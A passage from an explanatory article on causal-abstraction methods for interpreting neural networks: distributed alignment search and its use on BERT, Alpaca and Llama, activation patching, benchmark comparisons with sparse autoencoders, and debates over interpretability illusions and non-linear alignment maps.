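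The second test used pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", and putting "not" in both sentences reverses the direction of entailment. After training, BERT judged entailment perfectly on this task. The hypothesis had two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the original word entails its replacement. In layer 9, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00.

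Geiger and colleagues then learned a second rotation within the part of BERT's state that seemed to hold the entailment relation. This let them swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. Apparently, BERT had stored the two words, "taxi" and "car", and later layers computed their relation. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the first test couldn't show which was stored. Swapping a single object's identity in the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.50, so that network had kept only the relation between the objects. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a part of the state *can* stand in for a variable, but the network may store something more detailed there.

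### Price ranges in Alpaca

DAS still requires researchers to choose how many coordinates to swap, and trying every number is impractical in a large model. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. At first the entries of m can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the swap blends base and source. Training gradually pushes the entries toward 0 or 1.

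They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked Alpaca to say yes only if the amount was within the range. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, the answer is yes for $3.50 and no for $9.50. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

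| Intermediate variables | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range as a whole | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Random rotations score 0.60 without any learning, so a score of 0.70 is only weak evidence for a hypothesis. The first two hypotheses score much higher than the others, and they are compatible because the first only omits one of the two comparisons in the second. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than the one it reached by itself.

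A rotation with 16.8 million trainable numbers might fit peculiarities of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignments also held on new ones. They learned a rotation for the range $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to $2.51 to $5.51, where IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original range. IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". Alpaca's own accuracy was 0.84 in both cases. With the new answer words, the alignment failed mainly in the top layers at the last position, where the model presumably prepares the specific output word. These tests are strong evidence that Alpaca compares the amount with the limits, at least in prompts of this general form.

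Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was still 0.71 on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Alpaca may follow the same procedure on these questions and narrowly miss the right answer.

### Months, hours and carries

Researchers now use DAS to study many aspects of language models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to their choice of pronouns, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies it to their syntax across languages. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?"

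Language models represent the months in a circle, so Llama might move six steps around it. Or it might add 6 + 8 = 14, as it would with ordinary numbers, then convert 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues first used DAS to find where the calculation happens. At the last position in the prompt, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with an IIA above 95%. Just after the feed-forward part, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the resulting month now worked. They found much the same pattern for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

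They then swapped states between tasks. Putting the state from "6+8=" into a question about months made Llama answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as Llama normally gets these questions right. The reverse swap, putting the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, produced 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with the extra hundred, these swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, so a model moving around a circle of 12 should treat them alike. But Llama gave different numbers for them after the swap, which is hard to explain unless it had computed the ordinary sum.

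Llama often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues moved its internal state from such questions into addition problems, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. So Llama can often do the addition but then fail to convert the sum into a month.

Probes alone would have pointed to the wrong algorithm. They find the circle of months at the word for the starting month, but at the last position they can't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer left it at 86%. The 28 form groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths. Two of them, for example, track whether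 the sum is odd or even. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forward, and it doesn't explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

The search for a carry has been less successful. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to try to swap the carry entering a column in two versions of a language model doing four-digit arithmetic. On new problems, the swap produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other, even though it replaced more than half of the state's dimensions. As Wu and colleagues warned, a failed search doesn't prove that the structure is absent. The model might encode the carry in a way that no rotation can isolate, or it might add without computing a separate carry.

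## How far the interventions can be trusted, and their link to mechanistic interpretability

### One test under several names

Researchers outside Stanford also swap internal states between inputs, usually under other names. Vig and colleagues did so in 2020 to study gender bias in language models, the same year that Geiger, Richardson and Potts published an early version of the Stanford work. Researchers who look for circuits, the connected components that carry out a task in a network, call the swap activation patching. In 2022 Chan and colleagues published causal scrubbing, a method based on it, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The different names and purposes suggest that these groups developed the technique largely independently.

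A standard example from the circuits work is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose a researcher suspects that one attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, passes on who is giving the apple. The researcher runs the network on a source sentence with the first two names swapped, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", and saves the head's output, then runs the network on the original sentence, replacing the head's output with the saved one.

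John is the giver in both sentences, so if the head passes on the giver's name, the answer stays "Mary". If it passes on the giver's position, it now points to the first person named, who is Mary in the original sentence, so the answer should switch to "John". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wang and colleagues made such swaps on four heads in the language model GPT-2 small. The heads carried both signals, whose effects on the gap between the two names' scores roughly added together.

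In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues give these methods a common mathematical language. They compare two procedures. In one, researchers intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state into the algorithm's variables. In the other, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if both always give the same result:

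τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. "Solve" gives the values of all the variables after a run. The function τ translates network states into algorithm states by dropping the neurons that match nothing in the algorithm, grouping the rest by the variable they match, and reducing each group's many numerical states to a few values, such as true and false.

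To illustrate the definition, Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the equality task, with three possible shapes for each of the four objects. They found that the equation held on all 81 inputs, all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this completely, so the theory also covers approximate abstraction, and IIA is one way to measure it.

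Older theories of causal abstraction covered only interventions that replace a variable's rule outright. DAS needs to set the sum of two neurons without changing their difference, which such interventions can't do. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow an intervention to build the new rules out of the old ones. To set the sum of n₁ and n₂ to s, it adds (s − n₁ − n₂)/2 to each neuron, so their difference stays the same.

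The framework also covers several methods that look quite different from DAS:

- Path patching swaps the signal on a single connection. One component receives another's output from the source run, while the rest of the network still receives it from the base run.
- Causal scrubbing replaces the signals on every connection at once. If the hypothesis implies that a connection doesn't matter, the replacement comes from a random input. Otherwise it comes from an input that gives the relevant variable the same value. The network should still do its task if the hypothesis is right.
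- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a state as a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, and then reconstructs the state from the list. Researchers hope that each number stands for one concept. The rewriting serves as an alignment map, but only approximately, because the reconstruction is never perfect.
- Steering adds a fixed vector to the state to push the output in a desired direction.

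Even a linear probe fits in, since researchers can swap the directions that it reads.

The methods provide different kinds of evidence. Causal scrubbing tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a behavior, but it shows less about what the circuit's parts represent, because researchers never change a variable in the algorithm and check that the network's behavior changes to match. Steering can succeed by changing a part of the network's state that has the same value for every input. The network can't be using that part to tell inputs apart, and swapping its value between inputs would have no effect. Geiger and colleagues conclude that researchers may learn to control a network's reasoning through steering without learning how it reasons.

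### DAS and sparse autoencoders compared

*MIB* is short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and one half of it compares methods for locating variables. For each variable, researchers submit a location in the model and an alignment map, and the benchmark scores them by IIA. These are the results of Mueller and colleagues for four variables in Llama-3.1 8B, as percentages averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

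| Variable | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, questions about colors | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Position of the right option, school science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

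DAS did best on all four, which Mueller and colleagues do not find surprising, because it is the only method that uses the hypothesized algorithm to construct its directions. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is more informative. For both, the researchers used the algorithm only to choose which neurons or features to swap from a fixed set, and neurons did better. This counts against using sparse autoencoders to locate a variable that researchers already have in mind, but it doesn't test how well they discover variables nobody has thought of, which is a large part of their appeal.

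The carry was hard to find here too. In a second model, Gemma-2 2B, no method did better than chance. Mueller and colleagues hoped that others would try more complex maps, in case the models encode the carry non-linearly. Researchers did so in an open competition on the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that used non-linear functions were substantially better at locating variables. But a more flexible map can also raise the score without revealing anything new about the model.

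### The network or the search?

DAS adjusts its directions until the swaps produce the predicted outputs, so a successful swap may owe something to the adjusting. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, measured how much. They used 29 tasks, nearly all of them about English grammar, and the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same data. In one task, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They swapped a single direction in the state and measured the effect on the two continuations:

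effect = log [ p(is)/p(are) × p′(are)/p′(is) ]

Here p is the probability before the swap and p′ the probability after it. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" was four times as likely as "is" after it, the effect is log 16, or about 2.8. If the swap changes nothing, the effect is 0.

For the control, they replaced the right continuations with arbitrary words. In a task about gender, for example, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". The network has no mechanism for saying "dog" after a male subject, so any success must come from the search. Selectivity is again the real task's score minus the control's, here with effects instead of accuracies:

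| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the largest model, DAS has almost three times the effect of the probe but is less selective. The probe's selectivity can exceed its effect because its swaps sometimes shift the arbitrary words in the wrong direction. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one still groups the sentences by a real grammatical feature and makes only the answers arbitrary. It shows that DAS can connect a real distinction in the state to almost any output.

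In these tasks, the network's output often depended on what the probes had found. On the largest model, swapping the direction found by the probe had an effect of 3.42, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

Arora and colleagues also ran DAS on copies of the 1-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training. DAS found an effect in all of them, including the untrained copy with random weights. They note that Wu and colleagues had already found substantial effects in a randomly initialized model with a variant of DAS. This is possible because an untrained network's state still depends on its input, and its output depends on that state, so gradient descent can search for a direction that links input to output.

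### The dispute over illusions

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of a trained network's internal state can create an "interpretability illusion". The swap may change the output by activating a parallel pathway, even if that part of the state doesn't normally control the feature under study.

An example with two neurons shows how this could happen. Suppose the first neuron is 0 on the base and 2 on the source, but has no influence on the output. The second is 0 on every input, but would change the output if it were active. Neither takes part in the network's normal computation of the answer. The intervention replaces the sum of the two neurons on the base with their sum on the source, and keeps their difference on the base. The base state is (0, 0) and the source state is (2, 0), so the new state has a sum of 2 and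 a difference of 0, which makes it (1, 1). The second neuron is now active and the output changes, as if the network had stored the variable in the sum.

Researchers often prefer swaps to other interventions because a swapped component takes only values that occur for some input. This advantage can disappear when they swap only part of a component, as in the example, where the swap creates the state (1, 1), which no input produces.

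Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the definition of an illusion. They showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues saw in practice to the way those researchers had trained and evaluated their alignments, but credited the examples with advancing the field. Geiger is an author of both papers, which suggests that the two sides disagree less than the titles imply.

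The reply gives a good reason not to treat every such case as a failure. But some could still be failures, and a high IIA alone can't rule that out. Researchers also need evidence that the part they swapped varies and matters in ordinary runs.

### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS uses only rotations as alignment maps. Geiger and colleagues left this restriction out of the general theory because they worried it would exclude meaningful structure. Their definition accepts any invertible alignment map and leaves the choice of map to experiment.

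Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the definition empty. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, in every layer.
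3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible answer, without a tie.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the real numbers being uncountable, meaning that they cannot all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inputs are countable, so only countably many states ever occur in a layer. The map can therefore give each of these states its own code, with no two codes sharing a number in any coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the entire state. Since different inputs give different states, it also identifies the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm.

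A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, which usually gives a code that belongs to no input. The map's inverse must turn this code into some network state, but nothing so far determines which one. Sutter and colleagues pick an unused state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough such states, because uncountably many states lead to each answer.

A network that has only memorized the sums of all two-digit numbers can be made to look as if it carries. One coordinate is chosen to stand for the carry, and its value for 17 + 25 is replaced with its value for 30 + 47. With no carry, the algorithm gives 32 for the first sum, so the map sends the mixed code to a state from which the network outputs 32. The map acts as a lookup table, and a different table would make the same network fit a different algorithm.

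Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps in practice, using an invertible neural network as the alignment map. They started with the equality task. With linear maps, IIA for the correct hypotheses fell sharply in the network's third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With the non-linear map, it was close to perfect in every layer, so the results no longer appeared to show where the network computes the equalities. On an untrained network, the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%.

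The results on the task with Mary and John were even more striking. The hypothesized algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named and then answers with the other person. IIA reached 100% on randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training, so these experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

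The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. For example, the non-linear map never got much above 50% for the identity of the first object in the equality task, although the network's states seem to contain that information. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, IIA was low. But their other maps worked on unseen inputs of the same kind, and they don't know why. They also acknowledge that some real networks may violate the theorem's conditions that different inputs give different states and that every answer is reachable.

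On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. A map with eight non-linear layers was nearly perfect throughout, even though the model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000. This difference fits Sutter and colleagues' intuition that the model stores the relevant information linearly, though they say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model had accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

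### The probing dispute again

The same argument arose over how complex a probe may be. A powerful alignment map can supply an algorithm that the network lacks, just as a powerful probe can learn a task that the network hasn't. Tiago Pimentel, who supervised the work on the theorem, had defended complex probes in 2020 because they give better estimates of mutual information. That defense doesn't apply to alignment maps, because as they improve without limit, every algorithm tends toward a perfect score and the scores no longer help anyone choose between algorithms.

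Sutter and colleagues consider the probing dispute unresolved and recommend deciding case by case. A linear map is reasonable if researchers have reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise they have to weigh accuracy against complexity, as Voita and Titov did for probes. The theorem doesn't overturn the earlier results from DAS, which used rotations, but the effects in untrained models show that linearity isn't a sufficient safeguard.

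Tests on new inputs and comparisons with controls provide more protection. The alignment in Alpaca carried over to a new price range. Similarly, *MIB*'s hidden test set for the task with Mary and John uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Among the 2026 studies, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* already relies on controls. A simple control for the non-linear entries in the shared task could be to repeat each search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the scores are about as high there, the improvement came from the search.
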